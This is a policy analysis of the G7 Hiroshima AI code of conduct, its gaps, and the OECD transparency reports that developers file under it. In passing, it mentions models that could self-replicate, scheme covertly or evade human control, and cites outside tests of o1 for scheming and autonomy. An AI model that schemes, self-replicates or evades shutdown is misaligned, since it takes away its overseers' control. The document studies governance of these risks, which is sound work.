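EY supported the principles but asked for definitions of several terms, including "advanced AI system". It also warned that companies are reluctant to share their systems' weaknesses widely, and suggested confidential reporting to a trusted expert body. The G7 did not define "advanced AI system". The final texts refer to "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many tasks. The think tank suggests that the G7 left the term open to allow for future advances. This is plausible, but an open term also lets a company decide that its own system does not qualify.

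The G7 members reached agreement while Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, was visiting Washington and New York to coordinate AI policy with the Americans, according to Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023). On 30 October the leaders welcomed the principles and the code in the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). President Biden issued an executive order on AI the same day, and Britain opened its AI Safety Summit two days later. These two events gave the governments a strong incentive to finish, although no source shows that the events determined the deadline.

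The leaders still wanted guidance for everyone else who works with AI. On 1 December the digital ministers met online again and agreed on a broader package, the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers’ Meeting* (2023) lists its four parts: the OECD's report, guiding principles, the code for developers, and joint projects. The guiding principles now applied to all AI actors and included a twelfth, on the trustworthy and responsible use of advanced AI. The ministers also adopted a work plan, and the leaders issued a further statement on 6 December.

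### What the United States, the EU and Japan wanted

The questionnaire does not explain the code's contents very well, so the ten principles from September must have had another source. Disinformation was the governments' most common worry, but only one of the principles, on helping users identify AI-generated content, deals with it directly. Most of the others concern the safety and security of AI systems and what developers should disclose about them.

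The most likely source of the September list is the set of voluntary commitments on safety, security and transparency that the White House obtained from leading AI companies in July 2023, which the list closely resembles. The United States had good reasons to build on these commitments. Its companies had already accepted them, and a G7 version would encourage other governments to make the same requests instead of inventing their own. It would also extend the requests to developers that had made no commitments to the White House.

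The evidence for this is circumstantial. The ministers did not attribute any principle to a particular country, and *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct*, by another law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, mentions the commitments only as part of the national background. But Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, had argued in Luleå for voluntary codes "open to all like-minded countries", on the grounds that governments take time to work out how to regulate a new technology. The timing and similar wording strongly suggest that the commitments had some influence.

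The EU's main aim, which is better documented, was to build a bridge to the AI Act without weakening the Act. Jourová used the bridge metaphor in Kyoto, according to Tech Newsday's *G7 to agree on code of conduct for AI developers* (2023). The Commission told respondents to its survey that the G7 principles would have "no impact" on the Act or the negotiations over it. When the leaders approved the code, the Commission said it would complement the Act's binding rules.

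The EU also showed more interest in monitoring than a purely symbolic code would have needed. In its survey, it asked who should check that organisations follow the principles. The options were an internationally trusted organisation, national organisations, self-assessment or no monitoring at all. EY chose a combination of self-assessment and outside checks, with independent verification for some high-risk systems. The survey is only moderate evidence of what the EU wanted, since it included "no monitoring" as an option. But Vestager had mentioned risk audits in her May plan, which suggests a consistent preference. In the October draft, the G7 had already promised to "develop proposals" for monitoring tools, so the members agreed that such tools should exist but had not yet agreed what they would be.

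Japan wanted an agreement during its own presidency. It also planned to base its national AI guidelines on the G7 texts, according to Kyodo's *G7 sets out guiding principles for AI developers to address risks* (2023). Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, who had proposed the process, took a personal interest in it. Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023) reported that he attended a university lecture on generative AI during his summer holiday and warned the Kyoto forum about social disorder caused by false images and information. He appointed an adviser, Hideki Murai, to coordinate the ministries involved. A voluntary code suited Japan because MIC had favoured non-binding international guidelines since 2016.

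### Yoichi Iida's part as broker

Iida, who chaired the working group that negotiated the code, had extensive experience of this kind of work. He had chaired groups including the G7's digital working group in 2016 and the G20's digital task force in 2019, according to his profile at Asia Tech x Singapore, a technology conference. He had also been elected chair of the OECD's digital committee in November 2019. In 2023 he led the group that prepared the Takasaki meeting, and then the Hiroshima group, which had largely the same delegates.

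Iida's two posts made it easier to link the G7 and the OECD. The working group needed the questionnaire analysed before the September meeting, and he knew what the OECD's staff could deliver in two months. He also provided continuity within the Japanese government, remaining in the chair when MIC's minister changed from Takeaki Matsumoto to Junji Suzuki between April and December. MIC was also in direct contact with the Europeans. A ministry announcement that 上河辺 cites covers both the working group and a bilateral meeting with Vestager, when her transatlantic draft was due.

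Iida's contribution to the content is harder to identify. The profile credits him with "leading the discussion" to agreement, but conference profiles are meant to flatter, and no available account identifies a compromise that he proposed. His influence is clearest in the procedure. The members first described their concerns separately, then received a neutral summary from the OECD, and then discussed a list of principles. Opening with a Japanese draft, as Japan did at Takamatsu in 2016, would have invited the other members to defend their own approaches from the beginning.

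### The disagreements that the members left open

The G7 participants differed most on whether to make AI rules legally binding. The EU was about to pass binding rules and Canada had proposed some, while the United States relied on company commitments and Japan on guidelines. The ministers addressed this in one sentence of their September statement, which allowed each jurisdiction to take "a unique approach" to the principles through legal frameworks, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a combination of these.

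They had prepared this solution in Takasaki, where they accepted that members' approaches and policy instruments might vary. In *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies notes that the G7 did not try to harmonise these approaches, but its shortened quotation makes it seem that the "common vision and goal" itself varies. In the full sentence, the goal is shared and only the approaches to it differ. This distinction made agreement possible because no government had to give up a law or promise to pass one.

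It also makes the agreement less useful to a company that operates in several countries. The same safety test could be legally required in one G7 member and voluntary in another. Peter Schildkraut and Paula Millar, two lawyers who advise companies on such rules, called their article on the code *The Illusion of International Consensus* (2024). The members did agree on a fairly specific list of actions, so "illusion" is too strong, but the title is fair about enforcement.

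The members postponed other difficult subjects or used flexible wording for them. They left designing the monitoring until after the code was finished. On copyright and data protection, they settled for "appropriate" measures, which each country can interpret according to its own law.

Existing laws applied regardless of the code. The G7's data protection authorities had stated in June that developers and providers of generative AI must obey them. But the code gave people no new rights. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected in *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation* (2023) that someone harmed by an AI system could not use the principles to complain to a regulator or go to court. Under the G7's compromise, their right to do either would depend on where they lived.

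## What does the Hiroshima code ask of AI developers?

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which leaders welcomed on 30 October 2023, has a preamble and 11 actions on eight pages. It offers "voluntary guidance" to any organisation that develops the most advanced AI systems, including companies, universities and public bodies. Under the code, developers should apply the actions at every stage of a system's life, from design to use, and do more where the risks are greater.

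The code's wording varies in firmness. Developers "commit" to a few things and "should" do many others, while the G7 encourages the rest. "Commit" sounds the strongest, but a company that has not endorsed the code has committed to nothing, and the text does not explain how to endorse it.

The leaders issued the code and 11 guiding principles on the same day, with nearly identical headings. The principles were evidently written first, because the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* still contains a promise to write a code based on them. The code adds practical detail to the short explanation of each principle. For example, the principle on testing calls for internal and external tests, and the code also covers where and when to test and which dangers to look for.

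The code does not include the twelfth principle that ministers added in December 2023. Under that principle, set out in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, everyone who works with AI should look for ways to improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, other people's.

The code is milder on training data than the principles it is supposed to elaborate. According to the principles, organisations should support "appropriate transparency of training datasets". The code lists transparency as only one of several measures developers could take.

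### Testing before release

Action 1 is the longest and the most important for safety. Developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They should use independent outside testers as well as their own, and combine several methods, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do something harmful. They should test in secure environments and at several points, particularly before release. They should also document this work and try to keep track of the data, processes and decisions that went into the system.

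When they design the tests, developers "commit to devote attention to" seven kinds of risk, "as appropriate":

- **Weapons:** the system could make it easier to develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Cyber attacks:** it could help attackers to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The code adds that defenders can use the same abilities, so a developer may have good reason to include them.
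- **Health and safety:** it could cause harm by using tools or interacting with other systems, for example by controlling physical systems and interfering with critical infrastructure.
- **Self-replication:** a model could copy itself or train other models.
- **Harm to people and society:** it could discriminate, or lead to breaches of privacy and other laws.
- **Threats to democracy and human rights:** it could help to spread disinformation.
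- **Chain reactions:** a single event could set off others that affect a whole city, field of activity or community.

This list is remarkably specific for a G7 text, and governments had rarely discussed self-replication in such documents. But the G7 covered loss of control only in part. The item on infrastructure concerns what an AI system could do to a power grid, for instance, but not whether its developer could stop the system. None of the 11 actions is to make sure that people can override a system or shut it down, which the OECD's principles have included since 2024.

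The promise to "devote attention" is also weaker than it sounds, because a developer could study self-replication carefully, find that its model was capable of it, and still have kept the promise. But after the list, the code also commits developers to working with others to assess and adopt measures against these risks. It lets developers decide how far to reduce each risk, apart from a general aim that systems should not pose "unreasonable risks".

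### After release

Under action 2, developers should monitor a released system for vulnerabilities, incidents, misuse and new risks, and take "appropriate action". The G7 encourages them to consider rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, and to keep records of reported incidents. Record-keeping deserved firmer wording, since a company can hardly report an incident properly without a record of it.

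Action 3 concerns what the public learns. Developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release and keep it up to date. The report should cover:

- the tests for risks to safety, security, society and human rights
- what the system can do, and which limitations affect its suitable uses
- the system's effects on matters such as discrimination and privacy
- the results of the red-teaming that the developer used to decide whether the system was ready to leave development.

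Although the code does not define "significant", this is one of the easiest actions to check, because an outsider can see whether a report exists and covers these subjects. It is much harder to judge whether a developer has tested properly.

Action 4 is weaker. Developers should "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents among other developers, governments, civil society and academics. The information includes dangerous capabilities, intended or not, and attempts to get round a system's safeguards. Developers should share it with public authorities "as appropriate", and reporting should protect intellectual property. The code does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or name an authority to receive the report.

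### Risk policies and security

Under action 5, the G7 also expects developers to set up and disclose policies for identifying, assessing and preventing risks, to update these regularly, and to train their staff to follow them. The processes should cover the whole life of a system "where feasible". The G7's October draft, *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, did not include those two words. The action should apply long before release, because a policy written after testing is finished cannot guide the tests.

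Action 6 covers physical security, cybersecurity and insider threats. Its most important part concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so developers should keep them in a suitably secure environment and limit who has access. Developers should also have a process for managing vulnerabilities and a "robust" programme for detecting insider threats.

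Most of action 6 is firm by the code's standards. But the insider programme only has to match the protection that a company gives its most valuable trade secrets. This benchmark is convenient because companies already know how to protect trade secrets, but it reflects the harm that a theft would do to the company. If thieves could use a model to attack hospitals, the harm to everyone else might be far greater.

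### The other five actions

The remaining actions are broader, and most are less firmly worded.

Action 7 applies mainly when a system starts producing content for users. Developers should use watermarks or similar techniques to identify AI-generated content, "where technically feasible", and try to give users tools to check where content came from. The G7 also encourages labels that tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

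Under action 8, developers commit to carrying out and investing in research on safety, security and trust. "Commit" is one of the strongest verbs in the code, but the code doesn't specify how much money or effort is required, so nearly any research would count.

Action 9 asks developers to prioritize AI that addresses the world's greatest challenges, especially climate change, health and education. This action has little to do with preventing harm. Action 10 encourages developers to help develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, to use them. Both actions can apply at any stage.

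Action 11 concerns data, so it matters most before and during training. The G7 encourages developers to manage the quality of their data, reduce harmful bias, protect privacy and copyright, and obey the laws that already bind them.

The October draft had a stronger version of this last action. It would have committed developers to safeguards on personal data, copyrighted material and "other data which could result in harmful model capabilities". The final code omits the third category. This is a loss for safety, because keeping material on how to make a dangerous pathogen, for example, out of the training data could prevent a model from learning it. The other safety actions mostly deal with dangerous abilities after a model has acquired them.

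### Where the actions came from

EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the seven companies that made the eight White House commitments of July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The table compares the code with these commitments, as set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and with the OECD AI Principles before their 2023 and 2024 revisions.

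| Action in the code | White House commitments, July 2023 | OECD AI Principles, 2019 | What the code adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test for risks and reduce them | Internal and external red-teaming, with five listed risks | No "unreasonable" safety risk; traceability; risk management | Nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure, threats to democracy, chain reactions |
| 2. Deal with problems after release | Rewards for reporting weaknesses | Risk management at every stage | Monitoring for incidents and misuse |
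| 3. Publish capabilities and limits | Reports on capabilities, limits and test results | "Meaningful information" about systems | Risks to human rights; regular updates |
| 4. Share information | Sharing about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to evade safeguards | Little; governments should encourage the sharing of AI knowledge | Reporting of incidents |
| 5. Have risk policies | Disclosure of safety procedures | Systematic risk management; accountability | Publication of the policies; staff training |
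| 6. Keep systems secure | Protection of unreleased model weights | Systems should be secure | Physical security; servers and datasets |
| 7. Identify AI content | Watermarks or similar techniques for sound and images | People should know when they are dealing with AI | Other kinds of content, such as text |
| 8. Research safety | Research on societal risks and safety | Governments should invest in research and encourage others to do so | Disinformation and environmental effects |
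| 9. Address global challenges | AI for problems such as climate change and cancer | Benefits for people and the planet | Little |
| 10. Support standards | Shared standards for safety | Governments should promote technical standards | A separate action for developers |
| 11. Protect data | Research on protecting privacy | Respect for privacy and data protection | Copyright; quality of training data |

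Every action in the code has some precedent in one of the two older texts, and most of the safety content comes from the American one. The code's item on cyber attacks is nearly identical to the American version, including the remark about useful defensive applications. The items on weapons, tool use and self-replication also follow the American wording closely.

In the July text, the White House also said it planned to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct" for AI. Inflection AI, a signatory, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on commitments such as those made at the White House and would take them beyond the United States.

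The G7 mainly took some general standards and phrases from the OECD, though it weakened one of them. The OECD wrote in 2019 that AI actors "should ensure traceability", but the G7 wrote in the code that developers "should seek to enable" it.

The G7 also softened the American wording. The companies had promised to set up rewards for people who report weaknesses, or to include AI in their existing schemes, but the G7 asked developers only to consider this. The companies had promised "significant attention" to the listed risks, whereas the G7 asked for attention "as appropriate". They had agreed to limit access to unreleased weights to employees who needed it for their jobs, while the G7 referred more vaguely to "limited access". One likely reason is that the White House was working with a small group of companies, each of which could agree to its own promises. The G7 was writing for organisations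 all over the world, most of which it had not consulted.

But the code covers more than the American commitments. Those about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the best on the market. The G7 code has no such limit, and it adds monitoring for misuse after release, which is important because testers cannot foresee everything millions of users will try.

### An example: releasing a frontier model

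Suppose a company that wants to follow the code has nearly finished a general-purpose model that can write software and operate other programs. It should already have a risk policy, secure storage for the weights and some record of the data it used. The company now tests the model itself, brings in independent experts, and covers all seven listed risks as far as they are relevant.

The outside experts find that the model gives people with modest scientific training real help towards making a biological weapon. The company adds safeguards and asks the experts to test the model again. It now refuses most of their requests, but a persistent tester can still get some useful answers.

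The company has so far followed the code. It has looked for the danger, found it and reduced it. It must now decide whether to release the model, and the code gives very little guidance on that decision. The risk should not be "unreasonable", but the code has no test for what is reasonable. It does not specify how much help with a weapon is too much, how many experts should take part, how long they should have, or who should decide if they disagree with the company.

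The code comes closest to a prohibition in its preamble, where the G7 states that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI "in ways that" pose substantial risks to safety, facilitate terrorism or cause certain other harms. The October draft ruled out systems "that" did these things, so a developer would have had to ask whether the model itself was too dangerous. The final wording makes it easier for a developer to argue that it is releasing a dangerous model in a careful way.

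If the company goes ahead, it should publish a transparency report with the red-teaming results. But a detailed account of how the testers got help with a weapon could be dangerous. The White House commitments let companies leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The code has no such exception for these reports, although the general qualification "as appropriate" probably leaves room for one.

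The company might also let anyone download the weights. Under action 6 it should guard against "unsanctioned release" and unauthorised access, but this does not cover a release the company approves. The general duty to reduce risks still applies, so the company should at least consider what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards. The code does not specify whether it should then keep the weights private. Once people have downloaded them, the company can no longer monitor most uses or correct every copy, which makes action 2 very hard to carry out.

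If the company instead keeps the model for its own staff, it should still test and protect the model, because those actions cover development as well as deployment. But the public report is due only for a significant new release, so outsiders might never learn that the model exists.

Suppose the company then sells access to the model online, and three weeks later finds that criminals have used it to break into a hospital's computers. Under the code, it should act to stop the misuse and work towards sharing what it has learned. The code favours openness, but it does not clearly rule out describing the case in a general report a year later instead of telling the police and competitors that day.

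### How serious are the gaps?

Critics called the code vague as soon as it came out. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, described the new texts in *The G7 AI Guidelines* as an incremental addition to the OECD principles and "short on detail and substance". *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) was more favourable, calling the code more specific than many AI principles about who is responsible and what they should do. It quotes Anthropic as saying that the code "will inform our development and deployment practices".

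Both judgements are fair. The code adds to the OECD principles that companies should test whether their systems could help someone make biological weapons, and should publish the results. But it contains almost nothing an inspector could use to judge whether a company had tested enough.

The G7 did not define "advanced" AI or set a threshold for it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, suggest possible criteria, such as the amount of computation, the size and quality of the training data, or the types of input and output.

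The American commitments did set a threshold, but they also show how hard it is to write a good one. They covered models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If the frontier moves with each release, a company that stays slightly behind the leader never has to test its models under this rule, however dangerous they become. Fixing the frontier at its July 2023 level would mean that the rule soon covers a great many models.

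The code sets no threshold for which models it covers. This matters less than it would in a law, because the code is voluntary and a company that wants to avoid it can ignore it. The missing threshold is more of a problem with companies that say they follow the code, because they can choose which of their models count.

**The code sets no level of risk at which developers must stop.** This is its most serious weakness for safety, as the example of the biological weapon shows. The best defence of the omission is that nobody knew where to set the limit. The White House text itself calls the evaluation of models' safety and capabilities "an open area of scientific inquiry", and seven governments could not have settled the science in a few months.

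The shortage of time is a much better excuse for the lack of a common limit than for the lack of any limit. Without agreeing on a single number, the G7 governments could have asked each developer to decide in advance which test results would make it delay or cancel a release, and to publish those limits with the risk policies it was already supposed to disclose. Developers might have chosen lenient limits, but outsiders could at least have compared them and noticed if a company changed its limits just before a release.

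Habuka and Socol de la Osa propose a "2.0" version of the code that would sort systems by their potential for harm. They would also add standard formats for reports, audits, certification and ways for victims to obtain redress. These changes would make the code much easier to apply. But developers would still not know when to stop unless the G7 also decided what should happen to systems in the most dangerous category.

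The code is voluntary, with no regulator and no penalty. The G7 asked organisations to follow its actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and never presented it as a substitute for law. In a 2024 annex published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, G7 ministers planned to monitor only organisations that chose to commit themselves.

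The code is voluntary, but it can still have legal effects. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out that private contracts can refer to it and that courts may consider it when deciding who is liable for harm. These uses are the main substitute for a regulator, but the code's vague wording weakens them. For example, a hospital could buy AI only from developers who promise to follow the code. If the hospital later sued, the developer could answer that it had taken whatever measures were "appropriate", and a judge would find little in the text to contradict it.

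In its June 2025 appeal to G7 leaders, CAIDP also asked for clear prohibitions and for a duty to terminate AI systems that evade human control. The code does not include that duty, even as a voluntary commitment. At a closed-door lunch with world leaders during the June 2026 G7 summit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a new US-led alliance to set AI rules, but nothing binding came of it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

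The general defence of the code is that the G7 could agree on a loose text quickly and improve it later. The claim about speed is convincing, because a text with precise thresholds and penalties would certainly have taken longer than the roughly five months the members needed after the leaders' mandate, and they might never have agreed on it.

The G7 does not appear to have kept the code up to date. The code is described in its own text as a "living document", and the G7 leaders promised in their statement to keep both it and the principles current (G7, 2023). Yet CAIDP's list of the process's documents, which runs into 2026, still gives the October 2023 version as the code. The OECD needs the agreement of many more governments, but it revised its own AI principles in May 2024. The G7 could have copied the OECD's provision on shutting down dangerous systems into the code at any time since.

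G7 digital ministers returned to the safety of the most advanced AI at an online meeting on 20 October 2026. The chair issued a statement, and a high-level expert group is one option for the future, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

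## Do developers follow the code, and can outsiders tell?

Most of the public evidence consists of 60 reports that organisations wrote about themselves and the OECD published between February 2025 and November 2026. A company can disclose its practices in such a report without doing what the code asks. Even if it does comply, the code may not have changed its behaviour, because it may already have been testing its models carefully before 2023.

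### How the reporting framework works

Organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI may report if they are based in an OECD country, a GPAI member country or any other country that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, notes that the OECD defines advanced AI in nearly the same terms as AI in general. The word "advanced" therefore excludes almost nobody, which is how a South Korean preparatory school came to report alongside OpenAI. The rule on location has more effect, because China meets none of the three conditions and Chinese developers therefore can't report.

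The first version of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections. The sections dealt with identifying risks, managing risks and security, public reporting on AI systems, governance and incidents, labelling AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. Together they covered all 11 actions in the code. Nearly all the questions were open, with no limit on the length of an answer.

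The questions left out some of the code's most important safety content. None mentioned weapons or self-replication, although both are on the code's list of risks. Companies were asked which kinds of test results they publish elsewhere, but not what the results were or at what level of risk they would stop.

The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process) estimates that the whole form takes about three to four hours to complete. That is enough time to describe existing practices but not to introduce new ones. Microsoft's 2025 report has 60 pages and presumably took longer.

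The OECD publishes every report in full and does not check whether it is true. Under rules from the pilot of version 2.0, OECD staff check only that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. According to the notice above the current list of reports, the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the content before publication. The organisations vouch for the accuracy of their reports.

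Organisations that commit to the code and complete the form can appear under a "HAIP Brand", which the OECD describes as neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. Under the pilot rules, the OECD can remove an organisation that goes more than a year without reporting, gives false information or acts in a way that contradicts its report. This gives companies some reason to report accurately, because describing safeguards they don't have risks public embarrassment. But somebody else, such as a journalist or a former employee, would probably have to discover the contradiction first.

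### From the pilot to 60 reports

The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from 10 countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*. The organisations included large technology companies, start-ups, universities and firms that specialise in AI audits. The G7 members received the results on 18 September and planned to remove overlaps with other reporting schemes and build an online form.

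The framework opened on 7 February 2025, with a first deadline of 15 April. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that had committed to take part. Twelve had reports online by 23 April, but Amazon's did not appear until 31 October.

Sources give the size of the first round as 19, 20 or 25 reports because they counted at different times, as the publication dates on the OECD's list show. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* gives the total as of 23 April 2025, which was 19. (Its list of names has 20 entries because Rakuten appears twice.) The Canadian company TELUS Digital added the twentieth report on 28 May, and the OECD's September analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers those 20. Four more organisations reported in October and November, so Bogen and colleagues had 24 reports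 to study. The Indian company Infosys added the twenty-fifth on 29 December.

The OECD now says on its website that it analysed 25 reports in 2025. This must be a mistake, because five of them appeared after the analysis.

No more reports came out until 2 October 2026, when the OECD published 31. It had published another four by 19 November. Many organisations have reported twice, so the 60 reports come from about 44 organisations. Ten of the 35 reports from 2026 are French, including one from the Paris transport operator RATP. There were no French reports in 2025, and France's G7 presidency in 2026 probably explains the increase. The list still has no organisation from Britain or Italy.

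### Which frontier developers have reported

The table covers the best-known Western developers of large general-purpose models, as of 30 November 2026.

| Developer | Report in 2025 | Report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably: one American entry has no name |
| Amazon | Yes | No, though it pledged one |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
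| Mistral AI | No | No, though it pledged one |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

Meta's absence is the most surprising, because it accepted similar White House commitments in 2023. Inflection AI publicly welcomed the code that year but has not reported either.

A voluntary scheme is likely to miss the developers that outsiders most need to know about, since a company with weak safeguards has the least to gain from describing them. Staying away doesn't mean that Meta or xAI has weak safeguards, because a company may also do so if it sees no benefit or already publishes similar information elsewhere. The reports can't show why a company stayed away.

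In May 2026 the OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had promised to use version 2.0 of the reporting framework, but only about 20 of them had a new report on the website six months later. Some of the others may have submitted reports that the OECD has not yet published.

The yearly schedule has slipped too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft published reports in April 2025 but did not publish again until October 2026, almost 18 months later. The OECD was rewriting the questionnaire for part of that time, so the companies were only partly responsible for the delay. In the summer of 2026, their latest reports still described models that they had long since replaced.

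### How three developers described their testing

One question in the first version, on action 1 of the code, is how an organisation tests whether a system is fit to leave development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave very different answers in their reports, each titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

Anthropic's answer was one sentence referring readers to a section of its Transparency Hub, a website about its practices. OpenAI's answer was much more concrete. Before releasing GPT-4o, the company worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. It also named the American and British AI Safety Institutes and two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo. Apollo had tested OpenAI's o1 model for scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own aims. METR had tested how well the model could work autonomously and carry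 out AI research.

Google wrote more, mostly about how it organises the work. It distinguished evaluations, which mainly look for known risks, from red-teaming, which also looks for unknown ones. Its tests cover offensive hacking, persuasion, child safety and "self-proliferation", roughly what the code calls self-replication. In reply to another question, Google said outside groups had tested Gemini 1.5 using their own methods. Some worked full-time and others a day or two a week. Google did not name the groups, one of which was a government body.

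| Developer | Form of the answer on testing | Outside testers named | Test results in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One sentence with a reference to its website | None | None |
| OpenAI | Description with figures and examples | Two government institutes and two laboratories | None; links to published documents |
| Google | Long description of teams and methods | None, though it names hacking events | None |

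OpenAI's answer is the easiest to check because it names organisations that could contradict it. Google's description is informative but so general that it would be hard to prove wrong.

Anthropic's answer contains nothing to check, although the company may disclose just as much elsewhere. It reported that it publishes a system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) or an addendum with every model release. But its report relies heavily on web pages that the company can change. Most of the answers refer to the *Voluntary Commitments* part of Anthropic's hub, which describes current practice. Without an archived copy, a reader who follows the reference today can't tell what Anthropic was doing in April 2025.

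In their answers, none of the three companies mentioned a test that had delayed or prevented a release. All three answered "yes" when asked whether they used incident reports to identify risks, but a company could truthfully answer "yes" whether it read one report a year or had a whole team working on them.

The reports are more useful on the level of risk at which a developer should stop, a subject the code neglects. OpenAI explained that a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before release, and that one with a "Critical" score needs them before further development. Google described "Critical Capability Levels" for severe risks from misuse and from AI systems that deceive people. Outsiders can at least compare these thresholds, but each company sets its own and decides when a model has reached them.

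### What the OECD and independent researchers found

Announcing its analysis of the first 20 reports, the OECD (2025) stated that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Nobody had verified the developers' answers, so the evidence shows only that they report taking such steps.

According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, organisations with highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and larger firms had more advanced evaluation methods. Larger firms were also trying out watermarks and similar techniques, but few organisations used them widely, which suggests that the code's action on identifying AI content was still far from normal practice. Companies that sell to other businesses often disclosed information about their systems only in contracts, which the public cannot read.

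Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They reviewed 24 reports, received 110 responses to a survey and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, another ten described both these and particular models, and one focused on particular models. These differences make it hard to compare companies even when each has answered honestly.

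The study also found little that an outsider could verify. Most organisations didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described red-teaming but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well it worked. Some developers of large general-purpose models relied heavily on links to their own policies, even though they had the staff to write detailed answers.

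Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questionnaire. Many questions asked whether an organisation did something, so companies could reply that they had a privacy policy without explaining how it protected anyone. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, also attributed some of the wide variation between reports to the form's lack of structure.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's ten contributors, Joshua Meltzer, has since joined Amazon Web Services. The study is unflattering to large developers, so these connections do not seem to have softened its findings much. The survey is weaker evidence than the review of the reports, because the researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. Even in this group, which probably knew more about AI governance than most people, about half were familiar with the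 framework but did not know it in detail.

Following the links doesn't fully solve the problem. Several developers refer in their reports to their safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers and found the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18 per cent, while a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54 per cent. The assessment acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but this gap shows that most companies could do much better by adopting practices already in use.

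Outside checks are more informative when they test for something a company either has or lacks. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) recorded "No information found" on whether Anthropic had a framework for reporting serious incidents. In its own report, Anthropic had answered a question about sharing information on incidents by referring to its website and to an agreement with other developers. The institute did credit Anthropic with regular public reports on misuse of its models, and with a promise to notify the American government when a model needs more than the company's second level of protection. Anthropic was therefore sharing some information, in line with action 4.

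With the available evidence, outsiders can check compliance with a few actions like this one, where they can see whether a document or a reward scheme exists, but they can't judge whether a company's tests or its security for model weights are adequate.

The framework also has defenders outside the OECD. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* calls it imperfect but argues that no other transparency initiative has had comparable structure and support from states and companies. MLex reported from Paris in February 2025 that Sara Hooker, then head of research at Cohere, doubted that voluntary commitments would lead to much action in the long term but saw value in standardising some of the questions. The three answers on testing support her point about standardising, since their differences are visible only because all three companies had to answer the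 same question.

### What version 2.0 changed

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new form separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also takes account of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The form keeps its seven sections, but some questions differ. According to MIC's Japanese guide for new participants, it now combines multiple-choice and written answers.

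The revision was mainly meant to attract small and medium-sized firms, which had struggled with the first version partly because they lacked staff and often didn't know how their suppliers had built the underlying models. TELUS Digital, a large company that doesn't deploy advanced AI, had marked several sections as not applicable. The OECD says the revision extends the framework "beyond large model developers".

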